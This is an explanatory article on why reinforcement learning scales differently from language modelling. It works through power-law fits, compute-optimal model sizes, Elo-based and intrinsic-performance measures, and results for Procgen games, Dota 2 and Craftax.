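# Why reinforcement learning scales differently from language modelling: horizon length, environment interaction and the limits of compute-performance laws

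## What scaling laws say, and how learning by acting differs from learning from text

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform, or how large it should be, from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the amount of training data, or the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). Researchers fit such formulas to many small training runs and extrapolate to a large one before starting it. The best-known laws describe language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text.

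In reinforcement learning, another branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers started asking more recently whether reinforcement learning follows the same kind of scaling laws, and far fewer experiments have tested it. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviews more than 50 scaling studies, with language generation the most common task, and cautions that the laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies.

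### Power laws and the language-modelling result

Most scaling laws are power laws, which have the form y = a·x^b. The exponent b sets how fast y changes as x grows, and the coefficient a is a constant multiplier.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is the classic case, and it measured performance by test loss. The model reads text it was not trained on and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. For models with plenty of data, the paper's fit gives a loss of about 11.5·N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from half a billion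 to a billion. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. A coefficient smaller than 11.5 would lower the loss by the same proportion at every size, but each doubling would still reduce it by only 5%. On logarithmic axes the law is a straight line; the exponent sets its slope and the coefficient sets its height. Kaplan and colleagues warned against reading much into the coefficient, which depends on how one splits text into tokens.

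In the same work, Kaplan and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Training compute C is about 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many operations. The same budget can therefore train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. The compute-efficient frontier is the best performance reachable at each compute budget over all model sizes. Kaplan and colleagues found that along this frontier the optimal model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. Developers followed this advice, building GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters but training it on only 300 billion tokens.

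In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected the exponent to about 0.50 after training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Their three methods of estimating it gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Under the older rule, ten times the compute should go with a model 5.5 times as big and 1.8 times as much data, while under the newer one both grow by a factor of about 3.2. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times its size and had used the same compute, across a wide range of benchmarks.

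One of their three methods also shows where such an exponent comes from. It models the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for finite model size N and finite data D. Minimising the loss for a fixed compute budget C gives an optimal model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, the exponent is exactly one half.

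The gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50 arose from the smaller models in the 2020 experiments. Pearce and Song showed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) that the count of parameters and compute left out the layers that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers, which make up much of a small model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) that the learning rate also rose so slowly at the start of training that small models needed extra data to get past the warm-up. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the gap came from how the learning rate falls later in training, but when Porian and colleagues corrected that, the exponent moved only from about 0.60 to 0.57.

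The corrected rule, often quoted as 20 tokens per parameter, is still the reference point in current texts such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers now exceed it on purpose because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the amount given by the rule.

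Two careful teams worked on the same kind of model, with plentiful data and a clear measure of success, but their exponents still differed by almost 0.25, largely because of bookkeeping and training settings. Measurements in reinforcement learning are noisier, so the scaling results that follow warrant more caution.

### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a new observation and a numerical reward. Each such step is an environment interaction, the unit of data in reinforcement learning, as the token is for language models. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game used in several scaling studies, the observation is the screen, the actions steer and fire, and the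 agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. A run from start to finish is an episode, and its total reward is the return.

Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. An agent with γ = 1 − 1/T looks roughly T steps ahead, so 0.99 corresponds to about a hundred steps. With γ = 0, the agent optimizes only for its next reward.

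The value function is the return the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current policy. The learner estimates it, typically with a second network or a second output of the same one, and compares the estimate with the return that followed an action. The policy gradient, the method behind many of the results discussed later, uses this comparison to update the policy. After a batch of experience, the learner shifts the policy's parameters in the direction ∇log π(a|s)·(G − V(s)), averaged over all steps, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s, G is the discounted return that followed and V(s) is the value estimate. An action becomes more likely if the return exceeded the estimate and less likely if it fell short. The method is simple and general, but its updates are noisy because G depends on chance and on every later action in the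 episode as well as on the action being evaluated. Subtracting V(s) and averaging over more experience both reduce this noise.

AlphaZero, the program behind most of the scaling work on board games, learns by self-play, which means that it produces its own training data by playing against copies of itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and a network with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate many continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability or a good estimated result and that it has not yet tried often. It then computes new, usually better, move probabilities from how often it tried each move. AlphaZero uses these searches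 to choose its moves throughout a game. After the game, it adjusts the network so that the move probabilities come closer to those from the search and the estimate comes closer to the actual result (−1, 0 or 1). The improved network then guides the next searches. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version played a 100-game match against it without losing a game.

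### What changes when the learner acts

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the test loss used for language models, cross-entropy, which has a fixed meaning in information theory and falls smoothly as models improve. Designers choose rewards by hand, so the return may not rise smoothly as an agent improves. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that in the game StarPilot an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach a return of 5 or 10, but little more to reach 15 or 20. A curve of return against compute can therefore bend because of how the game is scored, not how the agent learns. Researchers have looked for substitutes, chiefly Elo ratings, which predict match results, and intrinsic performance, which is the least training compute that any model in the agent's family needs to reach the same return.

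The data also change with the agent. A collection of web pages is the same for every model trained on it, whereas an agent's policy determines which situations it meets. AlphaZero's first games are close to random, and it sees positions from strong play only once it plays well. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, so it must sometimes try actions that look inferior. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) gives this coupling of policy and data as a reason to expect different laws from those of supervised learning. In the language-model formula, D is the size of a sample from a fixed source. The corresponding number in reinforcement learning is a count of interactions whose content depends on how good the agent was when it collected them, so an agent may learn different things from a billion early interactions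 than from a billion late ones.

In reinforcement learning, reward often arrives late. A language model gets a correction at every token, because the right answer is the next token in the text. But a chess player gets only one result for a whole game, so a brilliant move in a lost game is treated as partly responsible for the loss. Such errors average out only over many games. The number of games needed depends partly on the horizon length, which is how many steps of later reward the learner credits to an action. A task could therefore be easy to perform but still take a lot of data to learn.

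Finally, the formula C = 6ND counts only the network's arithmetic and leaves out the work of producing the data. That is reasonable when the text already exists, but an agent's experience has to come from a simulator, an opponent or a physical machine, and a robot cannot practise faster than real time. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 second-generation chips to train the network on them. The chips differ, so the ratio is not exact, but most of the hardware clearly went into making data. Simulating the rules of chess takes very little compute, and most of the work was in the search before every move. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 for between 13.6 and 82.6 billion interactions. Because interactions take resources to produce and agents can need so many, the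 field has long been concerned with sample efficiency, or how few interactions an agent needs to reach a given performance. Sample efficiency is separate from compute efficiency, and an agent can have either without the other.

### Four meanings of "scales worse"

People who say that reinforcement learning scales worse than language modelling may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

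They may mean that the exponent is lower, so each doubling of resources improves performance less. This is the most serious version of the claim, because the disadvantage grows with scale. At the exponent of 0.076 from the language example, halving the loss took about 9,000 times as many parameters; at half that exponent, it would take over 80 million times as many. But the much-quoted 0.73 and 0.50 are exponents of optimal model size, not performance. They describe how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data, so a lower one does not mean slower progress. Hilton and colleagues report model-size exponents between about 0.40 and 0.80 for their tasks, which neither support nor refute the idea that reinforcement learning improves more slowly.

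A worse coefficient, unlike a worse exponent, shifts the line without changing its slope, so the agent needs, say, a hundred times the data at every scale. Such gaps can be huge. In the same experiments, the model-size exponents for Dota 2 and for a toy task of labelling handwritten digits were very similar, yet a model of a given size had to train around 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to be compute-efficient.

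Progress may also reach a lower ceiling, following the law for a while and then flattening however much compute one adds. The constant E sets such a limit for language models. Hilton and colleagues conjecture one for Dota 2, where the strongest agents' skill ratings departed from the fitted line, but they had too little data at that level to determine its form.

The last possibility is poorer predictability, where an agent may improve a great deal with scale but small runs do not reliably predict the results of large ones. Predictability depends heavily on the measure used. Zheng and colleagues fitted curves to small runs in StarPilot and in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, and used them to predict the performance of agents trained with ten times the compute. Forecasts of an Elo-style rating were off by about 6% in win rate. Forecasts of the same agents' mean return were clearly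 worse in StarPilot and missed by a wide margin in Craftax.

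## Measuring performance when there is no test loss

Mean return over many episodes, the obvious measure of an agent's performance, does not track learning evenly. In StarPilot, later points come more easily than the first ones because an agent that can aim and dodge also survives longer, meets more enemies and more often reaches the bonus at the end of the level. Scoring the same games with a bonus of 100 instead of 10 would change the shape of the return curve, even though the agents played the same way.

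Building a test loss by hand does not solve the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) tried this with AlphaZero agents trained on Connect Four. They took positions from random games, used a perfect solver to find the right moves and results, and measured how far the predictions of networks of different sizes were from these answers. The error in the predicted result barely changed with network size, first falling and then rising. The error in the move probabilities fell as networks grew but stayed far from the minimum, and the smaller networks did worse than giving every legal move the same probability. Yet larger networks were much stronger players. The test left out AlphaZero's tree search, and random positions may have little in common with those that decide games between good players.

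### Compute as the yardstick

Hilton and colleagues got around the problem by noticing that some scaling laws for language models do not depend on the loss values. The best model size for a given compute budget depends only on which model performs best, so any other score that ranked the models in the same order would give the same answer. They therefore looked for a way to rescale the return that would keep the agents in the same order and behave as smoothly as a loss, and they chose to express it in terms of compute.

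The definition starts from a family of models trained in the same way, differing only in size and training compute. The intrinsic performance of a policy is the least compute with which a model of any size in the family reaches the same return, averaged over repeated runs. Suppose a small StarPilot model first averages 10 points after 10^15 operations, a medium one after 4·10^14 and a large one after 2·10^15, and no other size needs fewer operations than the medium one. Every policy that averages 10 points then has an intrinsic performance of 4·10^14, including the large model's policy, even though its training took five times as much compute.

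With this measure, the compute-efficient frontier becomes the straight line y = x, because the best model at budget C has intrinsic performance C. The bumps caused by the scoring disappear, and the learning curves of different model sizes become regular enough to fit with a single formula. The frontier is straight by definition, so citing it as proof that reinforcement learning improves as a power law in compute is circular. The evidence is in how the curves of individual model sizes approach the frontier and fall away from it.

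Even that evidence depends on a fit with some freedom in it. Finding the model that reaches each possible return with the least compute would take too many training runs, so Hilton and colleagues fitted the constants of their formula together with the function that converts returns into intrinsic performance. That function must never decrease, but its shape is otherwise limited only by having to work for all model sizes. They also smoothed the learning curves and discarded the start of training, which in Dota 2 meant the first 2 billion interactions.

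When performance is measured in compute, one can no longer forecast the return at an unseen budget. With ten times the largest budget anyone has tried, the best agent will have ten times the intrinsic performance, whether its return doubles or stays the same. Converting that number back into a return requires knowing how return relates to compute in a range where nobody has trained an agent. Hilton and colleagues could estimate how quickly an infinitely wide network would learn StarPilot, but only up to returns that their real models had reached. Because of this limitation, Zheng and colleagues used an Elo-style rating for single agents instead. Intrinsic performance is also defined relative to one family of models. A better training algorithm reaches each return with less compute, which changes every agent's score.

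### From win rates to a power law

In a two-player game, win rates offer a measure that does not depend on how a designer hands out points. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player i a positive number γᵢ, the playing strength, and predicts the player's average score against player j as

Eᵢ = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe it as a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as their strength and a single draw picks the winner. A player with three tickets beats a player with one ticket 75% of the time. Only the ratio matters, so doubling everyone's strength changes nothing.

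An Elo rating r is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, r = 400·log₁₀ γ. A lead of 400 points therefore means ten times the strength and an expected score of 10/11, or 91%. In terms of ratings, the prediction becomes

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Studies of board games have found that Elo often rises by a constant amount each time training compute grows tenfold. On a plot this looks like a logarithm and not a power law, but Neumann and Gros pointed out that the two are equivalent:

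1. Suppose that r = c·log₁₀ C + k, where C is compute, c is the Elo gained per tenfold increase and k is a constant.
2. Reversing the definition of Elo gives γ = 10^(r/400).
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives γ = 10^(k/400) · C^(c/400).

Playing strength is thus a power law in compute, with exponent α = c/400. The constant k affects only the coefficient, which cancels when two agents on the same line play each other, so agent i's expected score against agent j is 1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α).

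In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Elo rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so playing strength scales as compute to the power 500/400 = 1.25. An agent with twice its opponent's compute is 2^1.25 ≈ 2.38 times as strong and should win 2.38/3.38, or about 70%, of their games. With ten times the compute, it should win about 95%. Jones's rule of thumb that an agent with double the compute wins two thirds of the time is slightly low, because two thirds corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1, as Neumann and Gros note.

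The exponent of 1.25 should not be compared with the much smaller 0.076 for language-model loss, because it describes a strength that can grow without limit, while the loss exponent describes an error that shrinks. The rate at which an agent loses to a fixed opponent would be a closer counterpart to language-model loss. For a strong agent, this rate is roughly γⱼ/γᵢ, which falls as C^(−α).

Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice between such measures can reverse a conclusion. If one chess program has 1,000 times the strength of the human champion and another has 10,000 times, they beat the champion in 99.9% and 99.99% of games, so by this measure they are almost equal. But when they play each other, the stronger program wins 91% of the time. Someone who only wants to beat humans at chess has no use for the extra compute, and Fogelson and colleagues observe that any cheap smartphone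 is now good enough.

### Where Elo ratings mislead

An Elo rating has no natural zero, because adding 100 points to every agent's rating leaves the predicted results unchanged. Jones set perfect play to zero using MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards of up to 9×9. Zheng and colleagues set zero at an agent that acts at random. Even with a fixed zero, ratings still depend on the other agents in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that adding near-copies of an agent can shift the ratings, and a scaling study includes many near-copies because it rates many snapshots from the same training runs.

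Neumann and Gros checked whether their pool had distorted their results by rating the Connect Four agents again, using only games that involved versions of the perfect solver weakened by different amounts of randomness. Strength grew with model size with almost the same exponent as before. The check is reassuring but not conclusive, because all the solver players share one strategy.

Elo also relies on skill being transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should tend to beat C. Three rock-paper-scissors players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively end up with equal ratings, so Elo predicts an even chance in games whose results are certain. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* reports milder cycles among Go programs and human chess players. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when skill is not transitive,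 long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets.

The Bradley-Terry model also requires the odds to multiply, which a consistent ranking does not guarantee. If A beats B two games to one, and B beats C two games to one, A must beat C four games to one. If A wins only 60% of games against C, the order is still clear, but no set of strengths fits all three results. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) constructs games of this kind in which the ratings put the players in the wrong order.

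This matters for scaling laws because games between agents at opposite ends of a curve reveal little about their relative strength. The weakest Connect Four agent was almost 1,200 Elo points below the perfect solver, so it should win about one game in 1,000, and several agents never beat the solver. Their ratings come largely from games against opponents of intermediate strength, and the slope of the law depends on multiplying the odds between successive opponents.

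Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and votes between chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. Yet in six of them, Elo or a close relative predicted the next result better than more flexible systems that can represent cycles. They argue that this is because most players have few games on record, so a system with fewer parameters to estimate makes smaller errors. With many games per player, the flexible systems do better if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Jones had every pair of agents on a board play 1,024 games, so this defence of Elo is weaker for experiments like his.

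Finally, perfect play limits how high a rating can go. In Connect Four, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of model size until agents came within about 10 points of the solver, then flattened. Neumann and Gros reasonably left those agents out of the fit, because agents that close to perfect play could barely improve. Without a perfect player for comparison, the flattening would have been hard to distinguish from a failure of the scaling law.

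### Natural performance metrics

Some single-player games also have a measure that follows a simple law without using intrinsic performance. Hilton and colleagues call these measures natural performance metrics. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent gets 10 points if it reaches the coin at the end of the level and nothing otherwise, they found that the fail-to-success ratio is such a metric. This ratio is F = (10 − R)/R, where R is the mean return. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has R = 9 and F = 1/9.

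Along the frontier, F fell as compute to the power −0.40 in the easy version of the game and −0.48 in the hard version. Ten times the compute should therefore reduce a failure rate of 10% to about 4.2% in the easy version and 3.5% in the hard one. Intrinsic performance cannot provide forecasts in meaningful units like these. However, Hilton and colleagues did not check the forecasts against larger runs, and they had to exclude early training, when F was above 0.5.

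The ratio is the odds of failure, just as γⱼ/γᵢ in the Elo system is the odds of losing to an opponent, so the CoinRun level can be treated as an opponent of fixed strength. A power law in F is then equivalent to a power law in the agent's playing strength.

For Dota 2, the natural metric was TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo that converts rating differences into win probabilities using a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Since TrueSkill is already logarithmic, Hilton and colleagues used e^(−αT), where T is the rating and α is a fitted constant. The result closely matched the intrinsic-performance fit except among the strongest agents, where the curve bends because of the suspected ceiling on skill. They tried two ways of adding a maximum rating to the formula, but could not tell which made more theoretical sense and doubted that the data justified another constant. They ran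 each Dota 2 model size only once, so the position of the bend is uncertain.

### Letting the curve bend

One can also keep the ordinary return and use a more flexible formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a power law whose exponent changes at one or more points, which they call breaks. With one break it reads

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

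Here y is the performance, x is the compute or another resource, and a is the limit that y approaches. When x is far below d, the bracketed factor is close to 1 and the curve follows a power law with exponent −c₀. When x is far above d, the factor behaves like (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another factor of the same form.

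Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula to Hilton and colleagues' StarPilot frontier, measured in plain mean return, and to Neumann and Gros's Connect Four results. They left the largest runs out of each fit, and the fitted curve predicted them well. They also compared the formula with four simpler ones on tasks outside reinforcement learning. It gave the best forecast on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the runners-up.

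The standard objection to broken power laws is that a formula with more adjustable constants will fit more curves, whether or not it is correct. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) counts 3 + 3k constants for a law with k breaks, so a single break takes six. Caballero and colleagues concede that a broken power law with enough segments can fit any smooth curve. They therefore judge the formula by its forecasts, and choose the number of breaks by testing on the largest of the runs available for fitting. This is the right kind of test, but most of their plots cover only the region around one break, and where to cut the data is another adjustable choice.

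Another safeguard is to penalize a formula for each extra constant. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) did this with a standard statistical criterion and found that a broken law justified its added complexity for scaling with training data, but a plain power law with a floor was better for scaling with model size. The penalty would matter a lot in reinforcement learning, because runs are few and noisy. Hilton and colleagues hesitated to add even one constant for Dota 2.

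Mean return extrapolated badly for Zheng and colleagues, but they fitted straight lines against the logarithm of compute. A bent curve might have done better, so their result does not rule out broken laws. A more basic limitation of broken laws is that the formula relates performance to one resource at a time, so it does not show how to divide a budget between model size and interactions. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the approach to several resources that vary together.

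No such formula can predict a sharp break well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues showed this with a small network learning to add four-digit numbers, whose performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed data up to about 415, almost exactly at the break.

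## Single agents: power laws in model size and interactions

Hilton and colleagues carried out the founding study of scaling laws for single agents, training agents in three very different settings. One was Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate a new level for every episode. They used StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot (in which the agent collects fruit and avoids other objects), partly because these games have less noisy learning curves than the others in Procgen. Each agent trained for 200 million interactions. The agents used convolutional networks, the usual type for images, which ranged from about 19,000 to 10 million parameters depending on the width of their layers.

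In one-against-one Dota 2, the scaled part of the network was a memory layer, which ranged from 512 parameters to 134 million. Another setting was a toy task built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At every step the agent sees a random digit, picks a label and gets 1 point if the label is right. Its choices don't affect which digit comes next. The networks for this task had between 62,000 and 32 million parameters and trained on about 34 million digits. In all three settings the agents learned with refined versions of the policy gradient.

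### The law and the best model size

Once they left out the start of training, Hilton and colleagues could fit the learning curves in every setting with one formula:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E).

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The left side falls as the agent improves, so it corresponds to a language model's loss, for which Kaplan and colleagues had used a formula of the same form. The term (N_c/N)^(α_N) is the penalty for a small network, and (E_c/E)^(α_E) is the penalty for little experience. In the easy version of StarPilot, α_N is 0.318 and α_E is 0.604, so doubling the network cuts the size penalty by 20%, and doubling the interactions cuts the experience penalty by 34%. The fit for the hard version implies that size cannot fully replace experience, because even an infinitely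 wide network would need about half as many interactions as the largest real network to reach the same final return.

The best model size for a given compute budget follows from this formula in four steps:

1. Every interaction takes a fixed number of operations per parameter, so in suitable units the training compute is C = N·E, and E = C/N.
2. Substituting this into the formula gives I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c·N/C)^(α_E). A larger network lowers the size penalty but raises the experience penalty, because the same budget now pays for fewer interactions.
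3. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which is where α_N·(N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E·(E_c·N/C)^(α_E).
4. Collecting the powers of N gives N^(α_N+α_E) ∝ C^(α_E), and so N ∝ C^(1/(1+α_N/α_E)).

The algebra is the same as in the formula Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models. The exponents for model size and number of interactions must add up to one, so a higher exponent for model size means a lower one for interactions. If the budget grows a hundredfold and the model-size exponent is 0.50, the best model becomes 10 times as big and trains on 10 times as many interactions. At 0.76, the value for Dota 2, it becomes 33 times as big and trains on only 3 times as many.

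Step 3 also shows that a compute-efficient agent stops training long before its network has learned all it can. With the constants for easy StarPilot, training the same network on unlimited interactions would raise its intrinsic performance about 7.6 times, which means it would match the best agent trainable with 7.6 times the original compute.

### The exponents overlap with those of language models

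The exponent of optimal model size was between about 0.40 and 0.65 in the Procgen games, between 0.66 and 0.80 in the MNIST task and about 0.76 in Dota 2. For language models, the careful measurement gave 0.50 and the older one, whose method was closer to that of Hilton and colleagues, gave 0.73. Both values lie inside the range for reinforcement learning. The survey by Sengupta and colleagues mistakenly describes the range of 0.4 to 0.8 as lower than the 0.5 of language models, although most of it is higher.

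Reporting the individual exponents to two decimal places also overstates their precision. Hilton and colleagues repeated the CoinRun fit on the same training runs, using the fail-to-success ratio instead of intrinsic performance. The exponents for the two versions of the game rose from 0.46 to 0.53 and from 0.43 to 0.48, even though the best model size should not depend on the measure as long as both measures rank the agents in the same order.

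They list several other reasons for caution:

- They did not train a separate agent for each compute budget. They used snapshots from longer runs, in which the learning rate may not have suited the shorter budget.
- The constants drift during training. In the MNIST task, α_E was clearly lower when they fitted the formula to early or middle stretches, and some large networks had not reached the compute-efficient frontier even at the end.
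- They scaled the width and the depth of the networks separately and did not look for the best combination.
- Learning curves in reinforcement learning are noisy, and they had only three runs of each Procgen setting and one of each Dota 2 model.

They therefore advise against conclusions that depend on the precise constants. They also suggest that the exponent might be about 0.5 in every domain if measured well enough, but call their own results inconclusive on this. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) makes the case more confidently. For networks that follow the rule C = 6ND, its equal-compute fit gives a model-size exponent of 0.52, close to the 0.5 its theory predicts, and it urges researchers in its title to turn from exponents to coefficients.

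Training settings can distort such measurements because the best settings may change with model size. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that control simulated robots by learning to predict the return of each action. When they enlarged the batch (the amount of experience that goes into each update), small networks became worse at predicting returns on data they had not trained on, while large networks did not. These agents train partly on their own predictions, and a small network's predictions are poor, so the more precise fit from a larger batch does harm. Testing all such agents with one large batch size would therefore underestimate how well small networks can perform.

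Fu and colleagues also divide the compute budget differently. They ask whether to use it for a larger network or for more updates per interaction, since their agents can learn from the same interaction many times. Their answer does not re-estimate the exponents above.

### The clearer difference is in the coefficient

The exponents alone don't determine the optimal model size or amount of data at a given budget, so the table applies the published fits to a budget of 8.6·10^16 operations. The ranges cover the easy and hard versions of each game, and the last column is the optimal amount of data divided by the optimal number of parameters.

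| Task | Exponent of optimal size | Optimal parameters | Interactions or tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 0.43–0.46 | 190,000–350,000 | 330–1,100 |
| FruitBot | 0.40–0.42 | 140,000–360,000 | 300–2,000 |
| StarPilot | 0.54–0.65 | 400,000–690,000 | 85–250 |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 140,000 | 550,000 |
| Language | 0.50 | 27 million | 20 |

For the same compute budget, the best network for a game is about 40 to 190 times smaller than the best language model. The language model's size is an extrapolation downwards, because the smallest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained had 70 million parameters. The MNIST task is the only exception. In its simplest version, the best network is about as large as the best language model.

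For the Procgen games, much of this gap comes from the type of network and the training method. A convolutional layer applies the same parameters at many places on the screen, and the training algorithm passes over each interaction several times. By Hilton and colleagues' operation counts, each parameter is used in about 2,100 operations per interaction in Procgen, compared with about 6 per token in a language model. A given amount of compute is therefore enough for far fewer parameters. StarPilot needs only about 4 to 13 times as much data per parameter as language modelling.

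Hilton and colleagues had the same problem when they scaled the depth of their Procgen networks. The optimal networks looked much smaller than in the width experiments, but only because the parameter count left out a final layer that held between 16% and 90% of the parameters and performed at most 2% of the operations. When they measured size in operations per forward pass (one run of the network on one observation), the two sets of results were much closer. They suggest using this measure whenever comparing very different types of network.

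None of this explains why the optimal Dota 2 agent trains on 550,000 interactions per parameter, while the optimal language model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. The Dota 2 network uses about 8 operations per parameter and interaction, almost the same as a language model. Hilton and colleagues think the cause is a longer horizon, and they used the MNIST task to test how horizon length affects the amount of data an agent needs.

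When two exponents differ, the size of the gap also depends on the compute budget. The Dota 2 line rises faster than the language line, and if both are extrapolated, they would cross after about 500 million times more compute. Hilton and colleagues' warning about the exponents fully applies to this extrapolation, but the gap within the measured range is several orders of magnitude, which is too large for their methods to explain.

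### Is the growth sublinear?

The optimal model size grows sublinearly with compute in every environment. The exponent 1/(1+α_N/α_E) is below 1 whenever α_N and α_E are both positive, so every law of this form has the same property, including those for language models. Sublinear growth only means that some of any extra compute should go into more data. If the exponent were 1, all of the extra compute should go into a larger network trained on the same amount of data.

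Intrinsic performance at convergence, however, grows faster than linearly with model size. If a network trains until more experience no longer helps, the experience penalty disappears and the formula becomes I = (N/N_c)^(α_N/β). Because intrinsic performance equals compute along the frontier, the constants must satisfy 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E. The exponent α_N/β is therefore 1 + α_N/α_E, which is always greater than 1. It is about 1.3 for Dota 2, 1.5 for easy StarPilot and 2.5 for easy FruitBot.

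This is not evidence of accelerating returns, however, because it follows from defining intrinsic performance as a compute budget. In easy StarPilot, a network of size N is the efficient choice at a budget proportional to N^1.53. Doubling the size of a fully trained network therefore makes it equivalent to the best agent from 2.9 times as much compute, but that figure doesn't measure how many more enemies it will shoot.

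Diminishing returns can only be shown on a measure that is meaningful in itself, such as the odds of failure. In CoinRun, these odds fall as a power law in compute with an exponent between 0.40 and 0.48, so halving them takes roughly four to six times the compute. This scaling can fairly be called "sublinear", but the term fits the loss of language models at least as well, so it does not distinguish reinforcement learning from language modelling.

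### Measuring the exponents with equal-compute comparisons

Hilton and colleagues fitted their formula to agents they had already trained and did not test its forecasts on larger ones. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study built around such tests. They used StarPilot and Craftax, and the learning algorithm A2C (advantage actor-critic), a fairly plain policy gradient method with a value function.

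Of the two games, Craftax is much harder. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a world of nine floors in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and weapons, and fights increasingly dangerous creatures. There are 65 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or defeating a zombie, and each earns the agent 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time it is completed in an episode. Completing them all earns 226 points.

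Zheng and colleagues first tested seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four sizes of network, at seven compute budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 operations. Because luck can make a mediocre setting look like the best one, they repeatedly resampled their runs, recorded the best settings each time, and fitted power laws to all of them. The best batch size grew with compute, with exponents of 0.39 in StarPilot and 0.26 in Craftax, while the best learning rate hardly changed. To check the laws, they refitted them without the largest budget and predicted the best settings for it. The predicted settings gave a mean return of 32.0 in StarPilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings in the whole grid.

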